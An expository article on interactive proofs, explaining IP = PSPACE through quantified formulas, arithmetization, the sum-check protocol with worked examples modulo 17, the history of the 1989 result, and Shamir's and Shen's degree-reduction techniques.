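# Interactive proofs for PSPACE and the work they demand of an honest prover

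## Alternating claims, provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power checks a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, proposed one version in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed another that year. The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in December 1989, extends this kind of checking to claims such as "for every attack on a system there is a response that contains it". The theorem guarantees that some prover can convince the verifier of any true claim of that kind, but it does not guarantee that the prover can do so in a reasonable time, which matters to anyone who wants to run such a procedure with real provers.

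The claim about attacks is an alternating claim: it combines "for all" and "there is". To write it exactly, describe an attack by $n$ bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a response by $m$ bits $y_1,\dots,y_m$. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be a Boolean formula, an expression that joins variables with values 0 (false) or 1 (true) by "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), and suppose that it comes out true exactly when response $y$ contains attack $x$. The claim is then

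$$\forall x_1 \cdots \forall x_n\; \exists y_1 \cdots \exists y_m\;\; \varphi(x,y),$$

where $\forall$ means "for all" and $\exists$ means "there is". If the attacker can adapt after seeing the response, the claim grows: for every opening attack there is a response such that for every follow-up there is a further response, and so on. Since a quantifier governs every variable, the whole formula is simply true or false.

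The order of the quantifiers can change whether a claim is true. Suppose an attacker takes over machine $x$ and the defender disconnects machine $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The formula $(x \vee \neg y)\wedge(\neg x \vee y)$ is true when $x = y$, that is, when the defender disconnects the machine that was taken over. The claim is true with $\forall x\,\exists y$ in front, but false with $\exists y\,\forall x$, because no single choice made in advance works against both attacks.

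Such a formula is also a game. In the MIT lecture slides *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games*, a player E sets the $\exists$ variables and a player A sets the $\forall$ variables, from left to right, and E wins if the formula is true. The game has no draws and a fixed number of moves, so one player must have a winning strategy, and the formula is true exactly when that player is E. AIhub's *practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) lists hardware and software verification among the uses of these games.

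### Short evidence, and where it runs out

A true claim that uses only "there is" has short evidence. To show that some response stops a particular attack, it is enough to name the response, since anyone can then substitute its bits into $\varphi$ and evaluate the formula. A claim that uses only "for all" has short evidence when it is false, because one attack that gets through refutes the claim that a fixed response stops them all. But the obvious way to confirm such a claim is to check all $2^n$ attacks, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$.

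When a claim has both quantifiers, neither shortcut is enough. The defender needs a response to every attack, which takes a table with $2^n$ rows. Someone who denies the claim can name one attack, but must then show that none of the $2^m$ responses contains it, which is another "for all" claim. Over several rounds, the defender's evidence becomes a winning strategy, in which each response depends on everything the attacker has done so far. Some strategies have short descriptions, such as "disconnect the machine that the attacker took", but someone still has to check that the strategy wins along all of the exponentially many lines of play.

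Complexity theory makes these differences precise by classifying problems by how the resources they require grow with the length $n$ of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. For example, a Boolean formula can be evaluated in polynomial time once all its variables have values. On an input of length 1,000, an algorithm with $n^2$ steps takes a million steps, while one with $2^n$ steps takes about $10^{301}$. Theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of feasible, although this is crude because it includes algorithms that take $n^{50}$ steps.

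The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a witness, a string of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether a given Boolean formula is satisfiable, and the witness is an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true. In coNP, the "no" answers have such witnesses. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a short certificate for the "yes" answer, and the textbook chapter *Interactive Proofs* notes that theorists do not believe one always exists.

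PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the algorithm runs. This much memory is enough for many very long computations because, in the words of lecture slides from the University of Washington, "space is reusable, time isn't". For example, an algorithm can try all $2^n$ assignments of a SAT formula one after another, overwriting the same $n$ bits each time, so SAT and the rest of NP are in PSPACE.

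Many two-player games also lead to PSPACE problems. In Geography, players take turns naming cities. Each name must begin with the last letter of the previous one, no city may be repeated, and a player who cannot name a city loses. Deciding from a graph of the permitted moves whether the first player can force a win is one such problem. Chess poses this kind of question only on an $n \times n$ board. As MIT points out, ordinary chess is not a good example, because its board has a fixed size and complexity classes describe how resource needs grow with input size.

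TQBF ("true quantified Boolean formula") is the problem of deciding whether a fully quantified Boolean formula is true. A simple recursive algorithm removes the first quantifier and solves what remains twice, once with the variable set to 0 and once with it set to 1. A $\forall$ requires both answers to be yes, and a $\exists$ requires at least one. The algorithm holds only one branch in memory at a time, so its memory is proportional to the length of the formula, by the calculation in East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems*. But it is slow, because $n$ variables produce $2^n$ branches. If every quantifier is $\exists$, TQBF becomes SAT. If every quantifier is $\forall$, it becomes the problem of recognizing tautologies, formulas that no assignment makes false.

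Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. This means that TQBF is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time translation turns any instance of any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula with the same answer. Any method of checking quantified formulas can therefore be used to check everything in PSPACE. If TQBF were in NP, then NP would equal PSPACE, and every true alternating claim would have a short certificate. Few theorists expect this. The conjecture that some true alternating claims have no short certificates is well supported, but nobody has proved it. Babai and Moran (1988) observed that nobody knew how to separate even polynomial time from PSPACE, and that problem is still open.

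### The definition of an interactive proof

An NP witness is the kind of proof that can be written down in a book. Goldwasser and her co-authors wanted to capture the proofs that a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners ask questions at the crucial points. They remarked that writing a proof down is harder, partly because the writer must answer all possible questions in advance. Writing down a winning strategy is hard for the same reason, since it must include a reply to every possible move by the opponent.

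In their definition the prover $P$ and the verifier $V$ receive the same input $x$ and take turns sending messages. The verifier can toss coins, and its total computation must stay polynomial in the length of $x$. At the end it accepts or rejects. Let $L$ be the set of inputs for which the claim is true. In the form that lecture notes from Stanford University use, the pair is an interactive proof for $L$ if it meets two conditions:

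- Completeness: if $x \in L$, then $V$ accepts with probability at least $2/3$ when it talks to $P$.
- Soundness: if $x \notin L$, then $V$ accepts with probability at most $1/3$ whatever prover $P^*$ it talks to.

IP is the class of all problems that have such a proof. The verifier's coin tosses are essential, because without them the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand. The transcript would then be an ordinary NP witness.

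Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated the definition with squares in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a whole number by a fixed number $m$. Modulo 7, the squares of 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 3 is not a square. Suppose the prover claims that a number $y$, which shares no factor with $m$, is not a square modulo $m$. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random $z$ that also shares no factor with $m$. It sends $z^2$ for heads or $yz^2$ for tails, and the prover must say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, $z^2$ is a square and $yz^2$ is not, so a prover who can recognize squares always answers correctly. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares with the same distribution, so no prover can do better than guess.

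A cheating prover has an even chance of passing one round of this test. The verifier can repeat the test with fresh coin flips and accept only if every answer is right. The new flips are independent of the old ones, so past rounds do not help the prover cheat, and its chance of surviving 40 rounds is $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion.

For protocols that sometimes also err on true claims, the journal version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, recommends that the verifier take a majority vote over repeated runs. With thresholds of $2/3$ and $1/3$, a standard bound on sums of independent trials shows that the vote over $k$ repetitions is wrong with probability at most $e^{-k/18}$, so 500 repetitions again bring the error below one in a trillion. The exact thresholds therefore hardly matter, provided there is a real gap between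 them.

Babai's version differs only in that the verifier must show the prover each coin as he tosses it. Babai named the verifier Arthur, an impatient king, and the prover Merlin, an "infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician" (*E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*). The test for squares would fail under this rule because it relies on a secret coin. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any problem with a secret-coin protocol also has a public-coin one, so the two definitions have the same proving power.

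### Three quantities to keep apart

The 1985 definition limits only the verifier. The prover has "infinite power", and the paper states that the length of the prover's computation does not matter. This was a sensible choice for a theory of what a weak party can verify, but it leaves open whether anyone could act as the prover. The paper also defines a class of problems whose prover runs within a given time $T(n)$. The journal version cites a result by Paul Feldman that a prover with polynomial memory always suffices, but polynomial memory still permits exponential time.

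The verifier's time, the honest prover's time and the power of a cheating prover are separate quantities. In the test for squares, the verifier does a few multiplications per round. The honest prover, which is the prescribed strategy $P$ for true claims, must distinguish squares from non-squares modulo $m$. This is quick for someone who knows the prime factors of $m$, but nobody knows an efficient method without them. A cheating prover fails even with unlimited power, because when the claim is false the message carries no information about the coin.

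In the definition of an interactive proof, completeness concerns a single prover strategy, and one may ask how much computation it needs, whereas soundness concerns every strategy. A protocol can thus have an efficient honest prover and still be sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, which is the best combination. If soundness is required only against cheating provers with bounded computing power, the protocol is called an argument system. The phrase "the prover is bounded" is therefore ambiguous, because bounding the honest prover makes completeness harder to achieve, while bounding cheating provers makes soundness easier.

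### Polynomials that differ almost everywhere

An alternating claim is already a game, but the verifier can't test it reliably by choosing the $\forall$ moves at random while the prover chooses the $\exists$ moves. If exactly one attack out of $2^{100}$ gets through, the claim is false, but a random attack exposes it with probability $2^{-100}$, and no feasible number of repetitions would make detection likely. Christos Papadimitriou had studied games against a random opponent as "games against nature". Goldwasser and colleagues called them an elegant characterization of PSPACE, though not an efficient way to communicate a proof.

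The verifier needs a version of the claim in which a single error spreads, so that a random question is likely to reveal it. Polynomials over a finite field provide such a version. A field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. For any prime $p$, the numbers $0, 1, \dots, p-1$ form a finite field when each result is replaced by its remainder modulo $p$. Modulo 7, for instance, $5 + 4 = 2$ and $3 \cdot 5 = 1$. Division works because $p$ is prime, so every number except 0 has an inverse.

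Let $f$ and $g$ be two different polynomials in one variable $t$, each of degree at most $d$, meaning that no power of $t$ higher than $t^d$ occurs. Then $f$ and $g$ take the same value on at most $d$ points of the field. Their difference $h = f - g$ is nonzero, has degree at most $d$, and has a root wherever $f$ and $g$ agree. Each root $a$ gives a factor $(t - a)$ of $h$, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$ has at most $d$ such factors. The argument depends on $p$ being prime, since it assumes that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Modulo 6, where $2 \cdot 3 = 0$, the polynomial $t^2 - t$ has degree 2 but four roots: 0, 1, 3 and 4.

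Modulo 7, take $f(t) = t^2$ and $g(t) = 3t + 5$. For $t = 0, 1, \dots, 6$, the values of $f$ are 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and those of $g$ are 5, 1, 4, 0, 3, 6, 2. They agree only at $t = 1$ and $t = 2$.

If the verifier picks $r$ at random from the $p$ elements of the field, it follows that

$$\Pr[f(r) = g(r)] \le \frac{d}{p}.$$

Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ over the field of $p$ elements agree at a random point with probability at most $d/p$, which the verifier can make as small as it likes by choosing a larger prime $p$. With $d = 100$ and $p = 2^{61} - 1$, this probability is below one in $10^{16}$, even if the polynomials differ in only one coefficient. Boston University's *IP = PSPACE* uses this bound to catch a prover who sends a false polynomial. The verifier picks a random point, and except with probability at most $d/p$, the prover must then defend a false value there.

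## How the sum-check protocol verifies a sum over exponentially many cases

Before the verifier can use this test on a logical claim, it has to turn the formula into a polynomial. The translation, arithmetization, starts with the variables and works outwards. A variable $x_i$ stands for itself. If the polynomials $a$ and $b$ already stand for two parts of the formula, the connectives become

$$\neg a \;\to\; 1-a, \qquad a \wedge b \;\to\; ab, \qquad a \vee b \;\to\; a+b-ab.$$

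When $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, these expressions have the values in the usual truth tables. The term $-ab$ in the last rule changes the result only when both parts are true, where $a+b$ alone would give 2. The rule follows from the other two because "$a$ or $b$" means that $a$ and $b$ are not both false, which translates into $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ and multiplies out to $a+b-ab$. The factored form is better for computing because it contains $a$ and $b$ only once each. The expanded form contains each of them twice, so using it could double the length of a formula at every level of nested "or"s.

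The degree also stays low. Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, and none of the three rules produces a degree higher than that sum, so the degree of the result is at most the number of times variables occur in the formula.

Take $\varphi = (x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge \neg x_3$. It becomes

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_3).$$

Unlike $\varphi$, the polynomial $g$ is also defined at points whose coordinates are not truth values, and the verifier will rely on such points. Modulo 17, for instance, $g(5,3,2) = (5+3-15)(1-2) = 7$.

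On 0/1 inputs, $g$ is 1 where the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 everywhere else. Adding up all $2^n$ values therefore counts the satisfying assignments:

$$\#\varphi \;=\; \sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

In the example the sum is 3, because $\varphi$ is true exactly when $x_3 = 0$ and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1. Anyone can add these eight values by hand, but with 100 variables the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms, so the verifier needs a prover's help to learn its value.

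All arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$, which must be larger than $2^n$ so that two different counts never leave the same remainder. With $p = 3$, the count of 3 in the example would become 0, and a satisfiable formula would appear unsatisfiable. In Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2005), the prover supplies the prime and the verifier checks that it is prime. For three variables, 17 is large enough.

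### Replacing two half-sums by one value

Kalai (2025), in *The Sum-Check Protocol*, explains what polynomials contribute by showing how a protocol without them fails. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is $S$. The verifier splits the sum according to $x_1$ and asks for the values of the two halves, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$. It checks that they add up to $S$, picks one half by tossing a coin, and repeats the process on that half until a single term is left. A cheating prover who puts the whole error on one assignment is caught with probability only $2^{-n}$.

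In the sum-check protocol, the verifier asks for a polynomial that contains both halves:

$$s_1(X) \;=\; \sum_{x_2\in\{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(X,x_2,\dots,x_n).$$

The values of $s_1$ at $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ are the two half-sums. It also has values at other points, such as $X = 5$, though these don't count anything. Since $s_1$ has only one variable and a low degree, the prover can send it as a short list of coefficients. If either half-sum is false, the polynomial the prover sends differs from the true $s_1$ at almost every point, so checking one random point tests both half-sums.

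Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced this technique for a different quantity, the permanent of a matrix. Applied to a formula, it works as follows. Let $d$ be the highest power to which any single variable occurs in $g$, and let $c_0 = S$ be the opening claim. In round $i$, for $i = 1, \dots, n$:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_i(X)$ and claims that it equals the sum of $g(r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},X,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$ over all 0/1 values of $x_{i+1},\dots,x_n$.
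2. The verifier rejects unless $s_i$ has degree at most $d$ and $s_i(0)+s_i(1) = c_{i-1}$.
3. The verifier picks a random field element $r_i$, sends it to the prover, and computes the new claim $c_i = s_i(r_i)$.

After round $n$ the verifier computes $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ by itself, and accepts if the result equals $c_n$.

Each round fixes one variable and halves the number of terms. After round $i$, the prover must show that $c_i$ is the sum of $g(r_1,\dots,r_i,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$ over the $2^{n-i}$ assignments to the remaining variables. After the last round, only the single value $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ remains. If the opening claim is true and the prover sends the correct polynomials, every check succeeds, so the verifier always accepts.

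The verifier does little work. In each round it receives at most $d+1$ coefficients and evaluates the one-variable polynomial they define at three points. It uses the formula only at the end, when it substitutes $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and applies the arithmetization rules. It sends only random field elements, so the protocol also works under Babai's rule that the verifier must reveal its coin flips. The prover does far more work, since $s_1$ alone is a sum over $2^{n-1}$ assignments.

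### An honest run and a dishonest one

For the formula $(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge \neg x_3$, an honest prover claims that the sum is 3. For its first message, it replaces $x_1$ with the variable $X$ and sums $g$ over the four values of $(x_2,x_3)$. The terms with $x_3 = 1$ are zero. The term with $x_2 = x_3 = 0$ is $X$, and the term with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$ is $X + 1 - X = 1$. So the prover sends $s_1(X) = X + 1$.

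The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 1 + 2 = 3$ and draws $r_1 = 5$, so the new claimed value is $s_1(5) = 6$.

With $x_1$ fixed at 5, the prover sends $s_2(X) = 5 + X - 5X = 5 - 4X$. The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 5 + 1 = 6$, as required. It then draws $r_2 = 3$, and the claimed value becomes $s_2(3) = 5 - 12 = -7$, which is 10 modulo 17.

In the last round the prover sends $s_3(X) = g(5,3,X) = -7(1-X)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are $-7$ and 0, which add up to $-7$, or 10 modulo 17. The verifier draws $r_3 = 2$ and computes $s_3(2) = -7 \cdot (-1) = 7$. It then evaluates $g(5,3,2)$ directly, also gets 7, and accepts.

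Suppose a cheating prover claims that the formula has 4 satisfying assignments. The correct polynomial $X + 1$ would fail the verifier's check, because $1 + 2$ is not 4. The prover instead sends $2X + 1$, which passes because $1 + 3 = 4$. The two polynomials agree only at $X = 0$. When the verifier draws $r_1 = 5$, the prover's polynomial gives 11, but the correct value is 6.

The prover has to defend 11 in the second round, so the correct polynomial $5 - 4X$, whose two values add up to 6, is again useless. Suppose it sends $5 + X$, and then $8(1-X)$ in the third round, while the verifier draws the same random points as before:

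| Round | Correct polynomial | Polynomial sent | Check | Random point | Correct value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X+1$ | $2X+1$ | $1+3=4$ | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | $5-4X$ | $5+X$ | $5+6=11$ | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | $-7(1-X)$ | $8(1-X)$ | $8+0=8$ | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The prover has passed every check between rounds, but it ends up claiming that $g(5,3,2) = 9$. The verifier computes 7 and rejects.

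The cheating prover could have escaped detection by luck. In each round, its polynomial agrees with the correct one at exactly one of the 17 points, which is $X = 0$ in the first two rounds and $X = 1$ in the third. If the verifier had drawn $r_1 = 0$, the claim after the first round would have been 1, which is correct, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. A cheating prover whose polynomial always agrees with the correct one at one point escapes detection with probability $1 - (16/17)^3$, or about 16.6%. That is far too high for practical use, but only because 17 is such a small prime.

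### The error bound

The same reasoning works for any formula and any cheating strategy. Call $c_i$ false if it differs from the sum it is supposed to equal. Suppose $c_{i-1}$ is false at the start of round $i$, and let $s$ be the polynomial an honest prover would send. The values $s(0)$ and $s(1)$ add up to the correct sum, which is not $c_{i-1}$, so a prover who sends $s$ fails the check at once.

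To pass, the prover must send a different polynomial $s^*$, also of degree at most $d$. By the bound for two different polynomials, $s$ and $s^*$ agree at the random point $r_i$ with probability at most $d/|F|$, where $|F| = p$ is the number of elements in the field. If $s^*(r_i) \neq s(r_i)$, the new claim $c_i$ is false too.

A false claim that lasts to the end leads to rejection, because the verifier computes $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ without the prover's help. So a prover who starts with a false $S$ can win only if its claim becomes true by accident in one of the $n$ rounds. The probability that at least one of these accidents happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, and therefore

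$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false } S] \;\le\; \frac{nd}{|F|}.$$

In the example, $n = 3$ and $d = 1$, so the bound is $3/17$, or 17.6%, slightly above the 16.6% that the best cheating strategy achieves. The bound holds however much computing power the prover has, even if it knows every value of $g$ and chooses its lies as well as possible.

The proof depends on the degree check. Without it, a cheating prover could send a polynomial that equals $X + 1$ everywhere except at $X = 1$, where it equals 3 so that the two halves add up to 4. This polynomial has degree 16, and the false claim would lead to a true one at 16 of the 17 points.

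The order of the messages is just as important, because the prover must commit to $s_i$ before it learns $r_i$. A prover who knew in advance that $r_1$ would be 5 could send $11 - X$. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 10, which add up to 4 modulo 17, and at $X = 5$ it equals 6, the correct value. After the first round, the prover would then have only a true claim left to prove.

### Proving that no assignment satisfies a formula

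A formula $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable exactly when it has 0 satisfying assignments, so the prover can show that $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable by claiming $S = 0$ and running the protocol. For example, the prover can show that a fixed response stops every attack by proving that no attack satisfies the formula for "this attack gets through". Every other problem in coNP translates into unsatisfiability in polynomial time, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

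The degrees stay small even for a formula far too large to check by brute force. For example, a formula might have 100 variables and 400 clauses, all of which must hold, with each clause joining three different variables, some negated, by "or". A clause with parts $a$, $b$ and $c$ becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$, which has degree 1 in each variable. The degree of $g$ in $x_i$ is then at most the number of clauses that contain $x_i$, so these degrees add up to at most $3 \cdot 400 = 1200$ over all 100 variables.

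The prover sends one polynomial per variable, with at most 1,300 coefficients in total. Modulo a prime just above $2^{100}$, the coefficients take up about 16 kilobytes. If the verifier enforces a separate degree limit for each polynomial, the error probabilities of the rounds add up to at most $1200/2^{100}$, which is less than one in $10^{27}$.

For this purpose Katz uses an even simpler translation, in which "or" becomes addition. A true clause may then have the value 2 or 3, so the total no longer counts satisfying assignments, but it is still 0 exactly when there are none. With $m$ clauses of three parts each, the total can be as large as $2^n \cdot 3^m$, and the prime must exceed that.

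The 16-kilobyte transcript convinces the verifier that drew the random points, but it is not a short certificate of the kind NP requires, because a third party who reads it later cannot tell whether the prover knew the points beforehand. A prover that knew them could have produced an equally flawless transcript for a false claim, as with $11 - X$ above. The protocol therefore gives no new reason to think that unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates, which remains doubtful.

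The protocol also takes one round per variable. Lund and colleagues note that a general theorem reduces the number of rounds of any interactive proof by a constant factor, but coNP probably has no protocol whose number of rounds stays fixed as the formula grows. Wu sketches the reason in *The sum-check protocol*. If such protocols existed, the prover could prove a claim of the form "there is a $y$ such that for all $z$ ..." by naming $y$ and then proving the rest, which is a coNP claim, in a fixed number of further messages.

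Babai had shown how to compress any fixed number of public-coin messages into two, a random challenge and an answer. A claim with a two-message proof can be written as "for all ... there is ...". The two orders of quantifiers would then be interchangeable for claims of this kind, and every claim with a fixed number of alternations could be rewritten with just two blocks of quantifiers. The polynomial hierarchy, the family of problems defined by such claims, would collapse, which most complexity theorists believe does not happen.

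Sum-check also works for problems beyond coNP. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if someone answers its counting questions. The verifier can run Toda's algorithm, send each counting question to the prover, and use sum-check to verify each answer. This gives an interactive proof for every alternating claim whose number of alternations stays fixed as the formula grows. A further idea is needed for claims whose number of alternations grows with the input, such as "for every opening attack there is a response such that for every follow-up ...".

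### Why the result was unexpected

Before 1989 theorists generally thought that interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary NP witnesses, as Lund and colleagues recall, and that the hardest problems in coNP had no interactive proofs. Sipser and Fortnow (1988) gave formal support for this view in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* They constructed an oracle, a black box that all parties can query but not inspect, relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof.

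Nearly every proof technique in complexity theory at the time gave results that relativize, meaning they stay true when all parties have access to the same oracle. No such technique could show that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser then conjectured that some coNP problems have none. Babai described the oracle results as an "emotional barrier".

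Noam Nisan got past it first. On November 27, 1989, he told a few friends by e-mail that the permanent has an interactive proof with several provers who cannot communicate with each other. The permanent of a matrix resembles the determinant, but all its terms have a plus sign, so a $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ has permanent $ad + bc$. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, it counts the ways to pair off two groups completely when only certain pairs are allowed. Leslie Valiant had proved that every problem of counting satisfying assignments can be translated into computing a permanent. Toda's theorem had just made such results more important, and the blog post *the speed of communication* (2012) lists it among the things that prompted the messages that followed.

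Nisan built on an observation by Richard Lipton about faulty programs. Suppose a program computes the permanent correctly for all but a small fraction of $n \times n$ matrices, and someone wants the permanent of a particular matrix $A$. They can choose a random matrix $B$ and run the program on $A + B$, $A + 2B$ and so on up to $A + (n+1)B$. Each of these matrices is random by itself, so the program probably gets all of them right. The permanent of $A + tB$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so these $n+1$ values determine it, including its value at $t = 0$, which is the permanent of $A$.

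Sipser and Fortnow's oracle had ruled out proofs with several provers as well as proofs with one. Since Nisan's method got around the obstacle to proofs with several provers, it might also get around the obstacle to proofs with one. Fortnow pursued this possibility, and on December 11 he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a single-prover protocol, which they announced by e-mail two days later.

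Their verifier starts from a claimed permanent for an $N \times N$ matrix and expands along the first row, which yields $N$ claims about smaller matrices. It then merges these claims two at a time. Given matrices $C$ and $D$ with claimed permanents $c$ and $d$, it asks the prover for the permanent of $C + X(D - C)$ as a polynomial in $X$. It checks that the polynomial equals $c$ at $X = 0$ and $d$ at $X = 1$, then continues with the matrix at a random $X$. If either claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$ larger than $N!$, and the probability of error is below $N^3/p$, which is less than one in 3,600 for a $10 \times 10$ matrix. Sum-check uses the same merging step, with the two halves of a sum in place of the two matrices.

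The honest prover in this protocol answers only questions about permanents, so a program that supposedly computes permanents can act as the prover. Anyone who doubts one of the program's outputs can run the verifier against the program, and the verifier will almost certainly reject the output if it is wrong.

Within weeks Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, replaced the permanent with the direct arithmetization of formulas, which made Valiant's theorem unnecessary. The direct version also makes it easier to see how the proof avoids the oracle result. The verifier needs the value of $g$ at points like $(5,3,2)$, which it can compute from the formula. A black box that answers only questions written in 0s and 1s cannot provide this value. Fortnow also argues that the result fails to relativize because of algebraic properties of the problems involved, though he presents this as a thesis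 supported by evidence, not a settled explanation.

The December 13 announcement set off a race to extend the method from counting to all of PSPACE. Babai thought there might have been somewhat more than a dozen competitors. Shamir ended the race on December 26 with an e-mail titled "IP=PSPACE".

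## Shamir's protocol for quantified formulas

Sum-check can prove how many attacks get through, but no single count settles a claim with many rounds of attack and response. The verifier needs to treat the quantifiers themselves as arithmetic. "For all $x$" means that the rest of the formula is true for $x = 0$ and for $x = 1$, and "there is an $x$" means that it is true for at least one of them, so the rules for "and" and "or" already cover both. If $p(x)$ is the polynomial for the part of the formula after the quantifier, possibly with other variables in it, then

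$$\forall x\; p \;\to\; p(0)\,p(1), \qquad \exists x\; p \;\to\; 1-(1-p(0))(1-p(1)).$$

Each step removes one variable. The last step removes the outermost quantifier and leaves a number, which is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The prover therefore claims that the value is 1. As Katz notes, the prime can have any size here, because 0 and 1 differ modulo every prime, whereas counting requires a prime larger than $2^n$. A larger prime still makes errors less likely.

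If we run sum-check with these rules and the verifier checks the product $s(0)\,s(1)$, instead of the sum, against the current claim, the protocol works for two or three quantifiers, but the messages soon become too long. If $p$ also contains a variable $z$, then $p(0)\,p(1)$ is a product of two polynomials in $z$, so its degree in $z$ can be twice that of $p$. The rule for $\exists$ has the same effect. Ordinary sum-check avoids this because adding two polynomials does not raise the degree.

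The first message describes a polynomial in $x_1$ after $n-1$ such doublings, so its degree can reach $2^{n-1}$ times the original degree. With 100 variables, the prover might have to send more than $10^{29}$ coefficients. The verifier couldn't read such a message, so the protocol would fail even when the claim is true and the prover is honest.

Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, gives a family of formulas for which the doubling really happens if "or" becomes plain addition. For $\forall x_1 \forall x_2 \forall x_3 \forall x_4\,(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3 \vee x_4)$, removing the last three quantifiers leaves

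$$x_1\,(x_1+1)^3\,(x_1+2)^3\,(x_1+3),$$

with one factor for each of the eight assignments to $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. Every further variable doubles the degree.

### Shamir's restricted formulas

Shamir's own protocol replaces "or" by $a+b$ and $\exists x$ by $p(0)+p(1)$, and keeps products for "and" and $\forall$. If negations apply only to single variables, a false formula has the value 0 and a true one has a positive value, which need not be 1.

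That value can be enormous. In $\forall x_1 \cdots \forall x_{k-1} \exists x_k\,(x_k \vee \neg x_k)$ the innermost sum is 2, and each of the $k-1$ products squares the result, which gives $2^{2^{k-1}}$. The prover cannot write this number down for large $k$, so it has to work modulo a prime that does not divide the value. Such a prime exists between $2^n$ and $2^{3n}$, where $n$ is the length of the formula. The value is at most $2^{2^n}$, and the range contains more than $2^n$ primes, so the product of these primes exceeds the value and they cannot all divide it. The verifier can safely let the prover choose the prime, because a false formula has the value 0 modulo every prime.

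In this version only $\forall$ doubles degrees. Shamir restricted the protocol to formulas that he called simple, in which at most one $\forall$ stands between any occurrence of a variable and the quantifier that introduces it. The degree in each variable then doubles at most once, and no message has a degree above $2n$. A worksheet from SLMath's *Foundations and Frontiers of Probabilistic Proofs* (2021) gives this formula as one that is not simple:

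$$\exists x_1 \forall x_2\,\big((x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge \forall x_3\,(x_1 \vee x_3)\big).$$

Both $\forall x_2$ and $\forall x_3$ stand between $\exists x_1$ and the last occurrence of $x_1$.

The remedy is to copy the variable. Right after $\forall x_2$, one introduces a new variable $x_1'$, requires it to equal $x_1$, and uses it from then on:

$$\exists x_1 \forall x_2 \exists x_1'\,\big((x_1 \Leftrightarrow x_1') \wedge (x_1' \vee x_2) \wedge \forall x_3\,(x_1' \vee x_3)\big).$$

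Now the only $\forall$ between $x_1$'s quantifier and its uses is $\forall x_2$, and the only one between $x_1'$'s quantifier and its uses is $\forall x_3$. The meaning stays the same because exactly one value of $x_1'$ equals $x_1$. Copying every variable after every $\forall$ takes at most about $n^2$ steps and makes any quantified formula simple.

### Shen's linearization operator

Alexander Shen found a repair that modifies the polynomials without changing the formula. His three-page proof appeared in 1992, directly after Shamir's paper in the same journal issue, and Katz teaches the theorem this way.

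The quantifier rules use a polynomial only at 0 and 1, so its values elsewhere are free to change. Shen's linearization operator $L_x$ replaces $p$ by the straight line through its values at those two points:

$$(L_x\,p)(x) \;=\; (1-x)\,p(0) + x\,p(1).$$

Since $0^k = 0$ and $1^k = 1$, this amounts to replacing every power $x^k$ by $x$. In Katz's example, linearizing both variables turns $x_1^5x_2^4 + x_1^6 + x_1^7x_2$ into $2x_1x_2 + x_1$. Linearizing every variable of a polynomial produces its multilinear extension, the unique polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable and takes the same values on all 0/1 inputs.

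Linearization needs its own rounds in the protocol because the verifier works with values at random points, where linearizing a polynomial can change its value. Modulo 17, $x^2$ is 8 at $x = 5$, but its linearization $x$ is 5. The protocol therefore has to reduce a claim about the linearized polynomial to a claim about the original one, just as it does for a claim about a product.

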